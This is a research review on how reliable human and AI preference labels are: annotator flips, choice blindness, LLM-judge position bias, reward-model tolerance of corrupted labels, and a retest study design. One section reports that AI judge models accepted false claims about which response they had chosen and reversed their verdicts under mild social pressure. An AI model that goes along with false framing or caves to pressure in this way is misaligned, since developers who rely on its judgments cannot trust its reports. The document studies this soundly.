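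Wu recruited 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of short responses from the public dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022. After ten of the choices, Wu asked them to write down their reasons on a new page, which showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For each participant, four of these ten pages showed the response they had rejected.

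The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them never objected. Nine of those 39 described the swap in a final questionnaire, so some people had probably noticed and kept quiet, although the questionnaire may have made them suspicious.

| What the written reasons drew on | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant objected that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
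| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, because the reasons were too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The experiment then swapped in the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

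Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, with manual checks. A second round of review reclassified 13 trials, so the split between groups is less certain than the detection rate. In the 111 cases where the reasons matched one response, 62% matched the original choice, even though participants could see only the other response. They may have remembered what they liked, or started typing without reading the page.

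### Why missing a swap is different from flipping

Participants never chose a second time, so their answers don't count as flips. They saw one response on its own and were asked what was good about it. Most responses have some good points, so a participant could write a sensible answer without preferring that response to the other.

Noticing a swap also depends on things that have little to do with preference. Someone with a firm preference could miss the swap because they trusted the page or skimmed it, while someone who had picked at random might notice because they remembered which text they had clicked. Participants then had to be willing to tell the researcher that the page was wrong.

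Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object still produce a corrupted training signal. In ordinary annotation, however, annotators click their choice before anyone asks for reasons, that click is the label, and nobody swaps the responses afterwards. The 91% of swaps that went unchallenged therefore can't be used to estimate the share of labels that are unreliable.

The experiment is better evidence about explanations. When participants missed a swap, the reasons they gave for the swapped choice were similar in length and timing to those they gave for their real choices. This fits the idea of constructed preferences, which people form when they are asked to choose. A developer who asks for written reasons as a quality check can't assume that a fluent explanation reflects a settled preference, or even the reason for the choice.

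Swaps might also cause annotators to flip their preferences later. Wu cites earlier experiments in which receiving the wrong face influenced people's later choices. A researcher could test this with chatbot responses by showing annotators each pair again a few days later and comparing flip rates for swapped and unswapped pairs. Wu lists retest stability as a topic for future work.

Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, less than the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported between crowdworkers and researchers. If the two answers were equally common, 56.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.12. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, which would give participants little reason to remember their choice. But agreement could also be low because the new participants had firm preferences that differed from the original crowdworkers'.

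### Fifteen AI judges told they had made the opposite choice

Developers sometimes replace human annotators with language models, so Wu gave 15 models from 2024 and 2025 a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The next message thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked for more detail.

Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original answer was still in the conversation. When the models' first answer was only a letter, with no explanation, four accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected almost all the false statements, so the increase reported in the paper's abstract, from near zero to over 50%, isn't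 typical.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly described the model's choice but argued that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median model gave in 91% of the time. (Wu leaves two models out of this result because a coding error had changed their messages.)

The paper also reports that models were more likely to accept a false statement when their first preference was weak. A preference counted as strong if it matched the human label and weak if it didn't. This measure is rough because a model can confidently disagree with the label. The paper has no similar breakdown for the human participants, so the experiment doesn't show that people miss more swaps on close pairs.

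### Asking an AI judge again

Sending an AI judge the same pair in a fresh conversation allows a more direct comparison with human retests. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff did this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), using 439 preference pairs and five language models released that year. The models repeated between 90.7% and 98.2% of their verdicts, a flip rate of about 2 to 9%.

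Some verdicts change even at the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at this setting. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs gave different verdicts about 5% of the time, counting changes to or from a tie. The verdict never changed in ten runs for about 87% of comparisons, and on the other 13%, two runs differed about 40% of the time. A single repeat would have given the same average without showing that most verdicts were fixed and a few were close to random.

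The average also varied widely between judges, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of the benchmarks.

The 13.6% average in *The Coin Flip Judge?* is not directly comparable with these rates, because that paper counts a flip whenever a verdict differs from the judge's most common one. The chance that two verdicts on the same pair differ would be between 14% and 24%. The paper also used 29 pairs chosen to be close, normal randomness settings and a random order of responses on each trial, which all tend to increase the variation.

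### Reversing the order

A judge that gives the same verdict when a request is repeated may still change it when the two responses swap places. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 17 judges with the responses in both orders. On average, swapping the order changed the verdict on 10% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

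Newer models seem to do better. For the 2026 models tested by Lukassen and colleagues, reversing the order changed at most 6 percentage points more verdicts than simple repetition did, compared with 37 and 21 points for two older models. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick the better of two summaries with no option to call a tie, and reversing the order changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts.

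A rate above 50% indicates more than noise, because noise around a fixed preference can't produce one. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q, it will choose the same position twice, and so two different responses, with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a Gemma model changed its choice on 78.8% of pairs when the two responses switched order. Under this formula, that would mean it picked the first response about 88% of the time.

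### How a judge can be consistent and wrong

Repeating an identical request runs nearly the same calculation on the same text, so any bias will usually repeat too. Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench show that repeatability is a poor guide to accuracy. The second column gives Krippendorff's alpha for repeated verdicts, and the last column gives agreement (kappa) with the correct answers.

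| Judge | Consistency on repeats | Verdicts changed by order | Kappa with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.61 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the four but by far the least accurate. GPT-5.4 was less consistent but about twice as accurate, as measured by kappa. Reversing the order showed Qwen's weakness much better than repeating the question did.

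Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Several of the eight models gave the same verdicts every time they judged the preference pairs, but the eight matched the dataset's labels only 65 to 78% of the time, and all were biased by the order of the responses. Some of the mismatches may come from the labels, since the rejected response is sometimes as good as the chosen one.

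Replacing people with an AI judge will therefore usually lower the flip rate, but the labels may not improve.

### How much corruption a reward model tolerates

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu took 160,800 pairs from the same public dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained two reward models on the result. One was a small text encoder with 86 million parameters (DeBERTa) and the other a language model with 2 billion (Gemma). Wu tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

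The paper measures accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the labeled winner higher, and reward margin, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds the loser's. A fitted curve suggests that swapping 16% of the labels would halve the margin for the small encoder, and that swapping 33% would halve it for the larger model.

Accuracy changed much less at first. For the encoder, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance, 17.4 points below the starting level, only when half the labels were swapped, which left no information in the data about which response was better.

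The Bradley–Terry model explains much of this difference. If annotators prefer A with probability p and a share ε of labels is swapped at random, the observed probability is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the correct score gap is 2.94. Swapping 16% of labels lowers the observed probability to 0.81, and the best-fitting gap falls to 1.42, about half. The model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair doesn't change. A smaller gap is appropriate when labels are less reliable, and doesn't by itself show that the model has become worse at identifying which responses people prefer.

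A perfectly fitted model would lose at least half of its margin once 25% of labels were swapped. Wu suggests larger models may tolerate more corruption, but the 33% figure could also arise because the larger model had not fully adjusted its scores to the noise.

The swapped labels did eventually make the reward models worse at choosing responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the one it scored highest, and graded the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The uncorrupted model's picks beat a random pick by 0.335 points, while those of the model trained with half the labels swapped beat it by roughly zero. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more responses. That would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer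 who watched only those scores would think the chosen responses were improving when they weren't.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline. Average accuracy on a reward model benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when random labels replaced half of the originals. About half of those random labels would have been correct by chance, so this test is closer to Wu's condition with 30% of labels swapped than to the one with 50%.

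### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Wu trained one set of models with the labels reversed on the 30% of pairs with the largest score margins, and another with the labels reversed on the 30% with the smallest margins. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both types of model, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact.

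The paper measures this damage partly by a "preference flip rate", the share of test pairs that a corrupted model ranks differently from the uncorrupted one. The rate compares two reward models, not repeated human judgments. For the encoder, it was 40% after Wu reversed the labels on close pairs and 23% after Wu reversed those on clear pairs. Swapping a random 30% of labels gave 20%, and swapping a random half gave 44%.

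Annotators also reverse their own choices mostly on close pairs. People choosing between lotteries reversed about 30% of their choices on hard pairs and about 1% on easy ones. So at first sight, human inconsistency seems to produce the most harmful kind of wrong label.

However, Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, which annotators don't do. Someone who leans only slightly towards A still picks A more often than B, and someone who chooses at random picks each about equally often. Wu's reversed labels always marked the response that annotators had rejected as the better one, which could teach the model the opposite of what people wanted.

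The result is also surprising under the Bradley–Terry model. If p is 0.55, reversing the labels changes it only to 0.45, whereas reversing the labels on a clear pair changes it from 0.95 to 0.05. Wrong labels on clear pairs should therefore harm the reward model more. One possible explanation is that pairs with a small margin were hard for the reward model but not for people, and their labels contained much of what the model still had to learn. If so, these are not the pairs on which annotators flip. A more direct test would take pairs that people find close and replace their labels with random ones, or with the choices the same people made the second time.

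### Converting a flip rate into a share of wrong labels

To compare human flip rates with Wu's thresholds, we need to convert them into the share of labels that go against an annotator's usual choice for a pair. A flip rate of 32% corresponds to a share of 20% if the annotator leans equally strongly on every pair, and up to 32% if some pairs are coin tosses and the rest are certain. The ten ChatGPT users may have fully reversed their choice on only 14% of repeated pairs, which would give a share between 8% and 14%.

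The encoder's 16% threshold counts only the swaps added to Wu's starting data, which presumably already included some unusual choices. A dataset with 20% of such labels has therefore not necessarily passed it. If 20% of the original labels went against the annotator's usual choice, swapping 16% of all the labels at random would raise the total to about 30%, since some swaps would restore the usual choice.

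Wu acknowledges this and estimates from the 63% agreement that the original data already contained 10 to 15% noise. The figure would be closer to 25% if everyone shared the same p, but it could be far lower if much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in taste.

Some of these labels also reflect near-indifference rather than error. If a reward model learns from them to give two nearly equal responses similar scores, those scores are accurate, although the margin between them is smaller than if the annotator had always picked the same response.

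### A training method that expects wrong labels

Some training methods try to correct for noisy labels. Older ones often assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let that likelihood depend on the pair of responses being compared. Their method, FA-DPO, extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without building a separate reward model.

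Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that distraction or tampering then sometimes reverses the label. They call this reversal a flip, even though nobody judges the pair twice. The training loss for each label is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that people prefer the labeled winner and ε is the estimated chance that the label is reversed. A small model estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is and how differently the language model currently scores them. Training alternates between this model and the language model.

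If ε is zero, the method is ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 training favors the response labeled as the loser.

The table shows how often the trained models preferred the correct response in test pairs with unaltered labels. The middle column gives the best result among five methods, including ordinary DPO and three designed to handle noise.

| Model and dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
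|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |

These are large gains, but the flips were simulated. Xu and colleagues used another small model to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as length, then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. The wrong labels therefore followed a fixed rule, which especially harms methods that expect random errors and suits a method designed to find such rules. They made the test somewhat harder for FA-DPO by letting it use only the length features to estimate the flips.

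Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, they also removed the pairs with the smallest differences in quality, where human annotators would be most likely to reverse themselves. This left 42,400 of the 61,100 pairs. UltraFeedback's original labels also came from an AI judge rather than people.

Without added flips, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the next best method on UltraFeedback and 0.4 points more accurate on HH_Golden. Its responses were about as good as those from the best alternatives. This test is more realistic than one with added flips, and it suggests a modest benefit at most.

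The method also can't distinguish, from a label alone, between an annotator who slipped and one who found the responses nearly equal. If 70% of labels on similar pairs favor one kind of response, the true preference could be 70% with no flips, or 90% with a quarter of the labels reversed. FA-DPO can separate these explanations only by assuming that flips depend on its chosen features in a particular way. If those features also predict which pairs are close, it may treat real uncertainty as error and train the model to be too confident.

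Repeating each pair once would show whether real flips depend on length or the other features in the model, but it would not separate these explanations either. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) don't show what real flips depend on, since both measure robustness by flipping labels artificially.

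## How to design a study that tells the causes of flips apart

An annotator who reverses 32% of their choices may lean towards one response, guess on some pairs or change their mind between sessions. Showing them each pair more times separates some of these explanations. But even unlimited repeats can't show whether a lean comes from occasional mistakes or from a weak preference, so a study needs other measurements too.

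### What more repeats can show

Preference change is the easiest cause to isolate. An annotator who makes no errors but changes preference on 32% of pairs between sessions will never flip within a session.

It is harder to distinguish an annotator who chooses their preferred response 80% of the time on every pair from one who chooses at random on 64% of pairs and always gives the same label on the rest. Both reverse their labels 32% of the time, regardless of the interval between judgments, and a third judgment of each pair doesn't help distinguish them.

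| Judgments per pair | Outcome | p = 0.8 on every pair | Coin tosses on 64% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Both the same | 68% | 68% |
| Three | All the same | 52% | 52% |
| Four | All the same | 41% | 44% |
| Four | Two for each response | 15% | 24% |
| Ten | All the same | 11% | 36% |

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) show in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that t judgments per item reveal only the first t moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Two judgments therefore give the mean and variance. The third moment adds only whether the distribution is lopsided, which it can't be if A and B are arbitrary names for the two responses. The fourth moment is the first to distinguish a uniform lean from a mixture of certainty and guessing.

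A flip rate of 50% is an exception. Tian and colleagues give the example of many coins, each flipped twice. If the four possible outcomes are equally common, nearly all the coins must be fair. Similarly, a 50% flip rate would mean that annotators were guessing on nearly every pair, as long as their preferences had not changed.

The number of pairs a four-judgment study needs depends heavily on which pairs the researcher counts. Someone who counts only the pairs with four matching answers would need about 2,300 pairs to distinguish a rate of 41% from 44% with 80% power, assuming independent pairs and a known flip rate of 32%. Counting the pairs that split two and two instead reduces this to about 150. But real annotators probably fall between the two extremes, and halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed.

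The answers would still show only how p varies. An annotator with a p of 0.8 might make mistakes on a fifth of clear pairs or have a slight preference on close ones, and the pattern of answers would be the same. Adding a question to each judgment can help separate these two causes, and it takes less time than having someone read the pair a third and fourth time.

### Strength, ties and time

Strength ratings help distinguish random slips from near-indifference, because slips should reverse strong and slight preferences equally often, while near-indifference should mostly reverse slight ones. The ratings are most useful when collected on both occasions. A change from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" needs only a small shift in opinion, but a change from "A much better" to "B much better" suggests a misreading or a real change of mind.

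A study can record indifference without complicating the flip rate by requiring a choice and then asking whether the annotator would have called the pair a tie. The answers show which choices were close to guesses.

Annotators may also be unsure because they can't judge the responses, for example when both contain code they can't check. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use stored preferences, let annotators mark a case as uncertain and kept this separate from finding no reply acceptable. A preference study could similarly separate "equally good" from "can't tell". More time or a reference answer might settle the "can't tell" cases but not the "equally good" ones.

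Response time takes no extra effort to record. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the link between quick choices and strong preferences in training, and reports much better results on image preferences than training on choices alone. *ResponseRank* also cites evidence that response times often correlate with the differences in value that models learn from choices. Response time is probably a weaker signal for long texts.

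How annotators read may be more informative than how long they take. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, but rereading was more common among annotators who agreed. Both habits take time, so a slow answer could reflect either indecision or care. These results concern disagreement between people, so a retest would be needed to establish whether going back and forth also predicts flips.

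### Obvious pairs and swapped sides

To estimate how often annotators slip, a study can include pairs in which one response is plainly worse, such as an answer to a different question. Nobody should be indifferent between these, so almost every wrong choice is a slip. If annotators choose wrongly on 2% of obvious pairs and slip equally often on other pairs, slips can explain a flip rate of only about 4%.

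Slips may be more common on ordinary pairs than on pairs where one answer is clearly better, because an annotator can spot an irrelevant answer without reading closely. Some of the clear pairs should therefore contain two long, similar answers, one with a serious error that is easy to overlook. If annotators often miss the error, careless reading probably causes some of their other flips too.

Kappa is a poor summary for obvious pairs. In *PairPref*, both annotators marked all 400 stored preferences as still valid. Agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because the answers didn't vary. The same will happen on obvious pairs if everyone answers correctly, so researchers should report the error rate.

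Swapping the two responses on some repeats can show whether an annotator chooses by position. Suppose an annotator always picks the left response on a share h of pairs. On those pairs, the choice repeats when the sides stay the same and reverses when they swap, so overall retest agreement is lower by h when the sides are swapped. If agreement were 75% with the sides unchanged and 65% with them swapped, the annotator would have chosen by position on 10% of pairs.

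Estimating the effect of position requires some repeats that keep the original order and some that reverse it. Qiu and colleagues reversed the order on every repeat, which works for similarity ratings but would mix position effects with other causes in a preference study. Even with both kinds of repeat, the difference in flip rates may be partly due to memory, because annotators may recognize a pair more easily when the order hasn't changed.

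### Asking annotators about their own answers

Researchers can also ask annotators whether they still stand by a label. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024), four annotators labeled 500 items for textual entailment and wrote one sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all 1,933 justifications without being told who wrote them. They endorsed 88.6% of their own. When the team removed the labels that annotators had given but no longer endorsed, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50.

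Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat a label as an error if the annotator who gave it endorses none of the justifications for it. But annotators saw everyone's justifications for an item together, so some may have changed their minds because of a colleague's argument, which would look the same as an error in the data. Having annotators judge their own reasons before they see anyone else's would help to separate errors from changes of mind.

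Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these labels in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that whether annotators rejected their own justifications depended much more on the annotator than on the item. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across items. Some people may simply judge their old work more strictly, but the estimate is rough because there were only four annotators.

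The same analysis suggests that disagreement is a poor guide to error. Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, though this result is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Annotators were also somewhat less likely to reject their own justifications on those items, which suggests that people who departed from the consensus often had a reason they still accepted.

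Written reasons are weaker evidence on their own, because annotators in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they had never made. So a study should also have annotators judge the reasons later.

A more direct approach is to show people their conflicting choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. One rule was that a person who chooses one lottery over another should always do so. About 85% wanted this rule to determine their choices, and 5% wanted its opposite. However, 46% of those who endorsed the rule broke it.

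The researchers then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices. Across all six rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in that 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, use a similar procedure because they think people's first choices may not reflect their real attitudes to risk.

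The evidence is weaker for repeated choices. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed each rule separately, using opposite rules as a control for people's willingness to follow any rule. Participants were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. The rule about repeated choices wasn't one of them, but only five or six participants had chosen its opposite, so the comparison could have missed a large effect.

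Nielsen and Rehbeck also note that their experiment can't identify indifference. An annotator who sees that they chose A on Monday and B on Thursday should be able to answer that:

- one of the choices was a mistake;
- they have changed their mind;
- either response is fine;
- they don't know.

Some annotators will call a choice a mistake just to appear consistent. To check for this, researchers can ask similar questions about a few pairs where the annotator made the same choice both times. If annotators often say that either response is fine on those pairs too, matching choices don't always reflect a firm preference.

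### Memory and the choice of delay

Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it without judging the pair again. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) found that 60% of survey respondents could reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier. It estimated that 17% of these respondents, or about 10% of the total, did so from memory. If annotators remembered and repeated 10% of their choices, a true flip rate of 32% would appear as 29%.

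Longer gaps within the survey didn't reduce respondents' memory of their earlier answers, and neither did a task designed to interfere with it. Spacing repeats further apart in a single session may therefore do little to stop annotators from remembering their earlier labels. Respondents were also better at reproducing extreme answers. If the same is true of preference labels, memory will make strong preferences look more stable than they are.

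Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) tested recall after four months and point out that people can repeat an answer simply because their attitude hasn't changed. Asking annotators to guess their earlier choice is a poor test of memory, because someone with a firm preference can guess correctly without remembering it. Researchers can first ask annotators whether they recognize the pair, then compare flip rates on recognized and unrecognized pairs. Recognition may depend on how strong the preference was, so the comparison should use pairs with similar strength ratings.

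Studies use no standard interval between the two judgments. Among the papers reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues that waited beyond the original session, the delay ranged from a few minutes to a year. Flips could become more common with longer delays because memory fades or because preferences change, so varying the delay alone can't distinguish the two causes.

A third session can help, because a new preference should usually last, while annotators should repeat a new guess only about half the time.

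### Transitivity as a substitute for repeats

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes a consistency check in which an annotator compares three responses two at a time. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A forms a cycle, which counts as inconsistent. The check takes only one session, and because no pair is repeated, it mostly avoids the risk that annotators repeat a label from memory.

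Its main weakness is that random answers usually pass. When annotators must choose a winner, six of the eight possible sets of answers contain no cycle, so someone guessing passes 75% of the time. Allowing ties lowers this to 48% (13 of 27 sets). The paper concludes that the method is unsuitable for forced choices, which many preference datasets use.

Checking for cycles also makes annotators look more consistent than a retest would. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and an annotator has an 80% chance of preferring A to B and the same chance of preferring B to C. The chance of preferring A to C is then 94%, and the three answers will contain no cycle 92% of the time, which is a score of 0.70 after correcting for chance. Repeating the same three pairs would give an average retest agreement of 75%, or a kappa of 0.50.

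A stable rule can also produce a cycle. An annotator who picks whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, tone and brevity can produce the same cycle every time. According to the paper, the method works less well for broad criteria such as overall quality, because people may focus on different aspects of different pairs. Most preference labels use broad criteria.

A transitivity check also can't detect a change of preference between sessions, since an annotator's preferences may be consistent within each one. The check requires separately judged pairs, because a ranking of several responses can't contain a cycle. It works best as a quick screen for extreme carelessness in data that already contain suitable sets of three pairs.

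### Weighting annotators by stability

Some researchers use repeated questions to decide how much weight to give each person. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how robots should behave in 1,800 situations. Participants chose one or more of five actions for each situation, and 20 situations appeared twice without notice. Selecting or leaving out each action counted as one decision, so the repeats covered 100 decisions. Each participant's weight was the share of these decisions that stayed the same. The team used the weights to average how well AI models predicted each person's choices.

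Zhang and colleagues compared people only with themselves, to reduce the influence of noise while preserving differences in taste. Their weights leave the labels unchanged but depend partly on how many actions a person selects. Someone who picks one of the five actions at random each time will repeat 68% of the decisions, while someone who picks two at random will repeat 52%. Someone who selects all five every time gets the full weight.

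A broader objection to weighting annotators by stability is that it favors people who use simple rules. In the kidney studies, participants with stable answers relied increasingly on their most important feature, while many with less stable answers considered several. Weighting by stability can also give full weight to someone who is consistently wrong. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who marks the same true claim about vitamin D as false both times.

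If a company weights annotators at all, it should compare them on the same pairs, so that it doesn't penalize anyone for receiving close ones. It should rely mainly on errors on obvious pairs, which are better evidence of carelessness than flips between two good answers. To allow for uncertain labels, it could give less weight to close pairs rather than to the annotators who judged them.

### A protocol for a preference dataset

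The following design would take 60 annotators through three sessions, one week apart. It uses 120 core pairs, drawn at random so that the results represent the dataset. Each annotator judges 20 core pairs, and ten annotators judge each pair. Retest and inter-annotator agreement are then based on the same pairs and people.

Annotators make 60 judgments in each of the first two sessions: two on each of their 20 core pairs, five on obvious pairs and 15 on ordinary pairs that appear only once. At least 20 other items separate the two showings of a core pair, and the software randomizes which response appears on which side every time. Annotators must choose one response, then say whether it is much better, slightly better or not really different. The software records the time taken. At the end of the second session, annotators say which of a few core pairs they recognized from the week before.

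In a short third session, each annotator judges ten core pairs again, mostly pairs they answered inconsistently, plus a few they answered consistently. They see their earlier choices only after judging the pairs again, and then explain any conflicts and give reasons for their choices. Asking for reasons earlier could make the pairs easier to remember.

The 60 annotators make 7,800 judgments in total, which would cost $7,800 at a dollar each, although 1,800 of them are ordinary labels that the developer can use for training. Dropouts add to the cost. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, only 16 of the 30 people who began the first task completed both rounds of all four tasks, so a team might need to recruit about 115 people to finish with 60.

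Each of the first two sessions yields 1,200 repeated comparisons, well above the roughly 450 needed to distinguish flip rates of 32% and 41%. The surplus allows for correlation between answers from the same person.

The report on the study should include:

- flip rates within and between sessions, split by strength rating and by whether the sides changed;
- inter-annotator agreement on the core pairs, comparing one person's answers in the first session with another's in the second;
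- the gap between that figure and between-session retest agreement;
- the error rate on obvious pairs;
- how often four answers from the same person split four to none, three to one and two to two;
- how often annotators kept a new preference in the third session.

It should give percentages as well as kappas, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated use of the same people and pairs.

The table shows what five annotators would do if each had a between-session flip rate of 32% for a different reason. A switch means both answers in the second session contradict both answers in the first. The position case is an average over randomized sides.

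| Cause of flips | Flips within a session | Wrong on obvious pairs | Switches kept in the third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on 20% of all choices | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| Coin tosses on 64% of pairs | 32% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the left response on 64% of pairs | 32% | 0% | 50% |
| Changes preference on 32% of pairs | 0% | 0% | 68–100% |
| Coin tosses on 64% of pairs, remembered until the session ends | 0% | 0% | 50% |

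Researchers can identify the annotator who slips by checking for errors on obvious pairs. The annotator who tosses a coin and the one who picks the left response look identical in the table, but the one who picks the left response never flips when the responses stay on the same sides and flips on 64% of pairs when they swap sides. The annotator who tosses a coin should also mark many pairs as having no real difference.

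Random guesses that annotators remember are easy to mistake for real changes of preference, since neither produces flips within a session. The third session distinguishes them because labels from remembered guesses should stay the same half the time, while labels from changed preferences should stay the same at least 68% of the time, even if preferences keep changing at the same rate.

Several causes will operate together in practice. Suppose annotators flip 22% of their choices within a session and 27% between sessions, and choose wrongly on 2% of obvious pairs. Slips would explain at most about 4 of the 22 percentage points, and close pairs, position habits and misreading would explain the remaining 18 or more. By the true-and-error formula, the 5-point increase between sessions would mean that about 9% of preferences had switched, if memory didn't cause the difference.

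A developer who only wants to know whether annotators differ in lasting ways can drop the third session and show each core pair once in each of the first two. This reduces each annotator's judgments from 130 to 80 and still measures both kinds of agreement on the same pairs.
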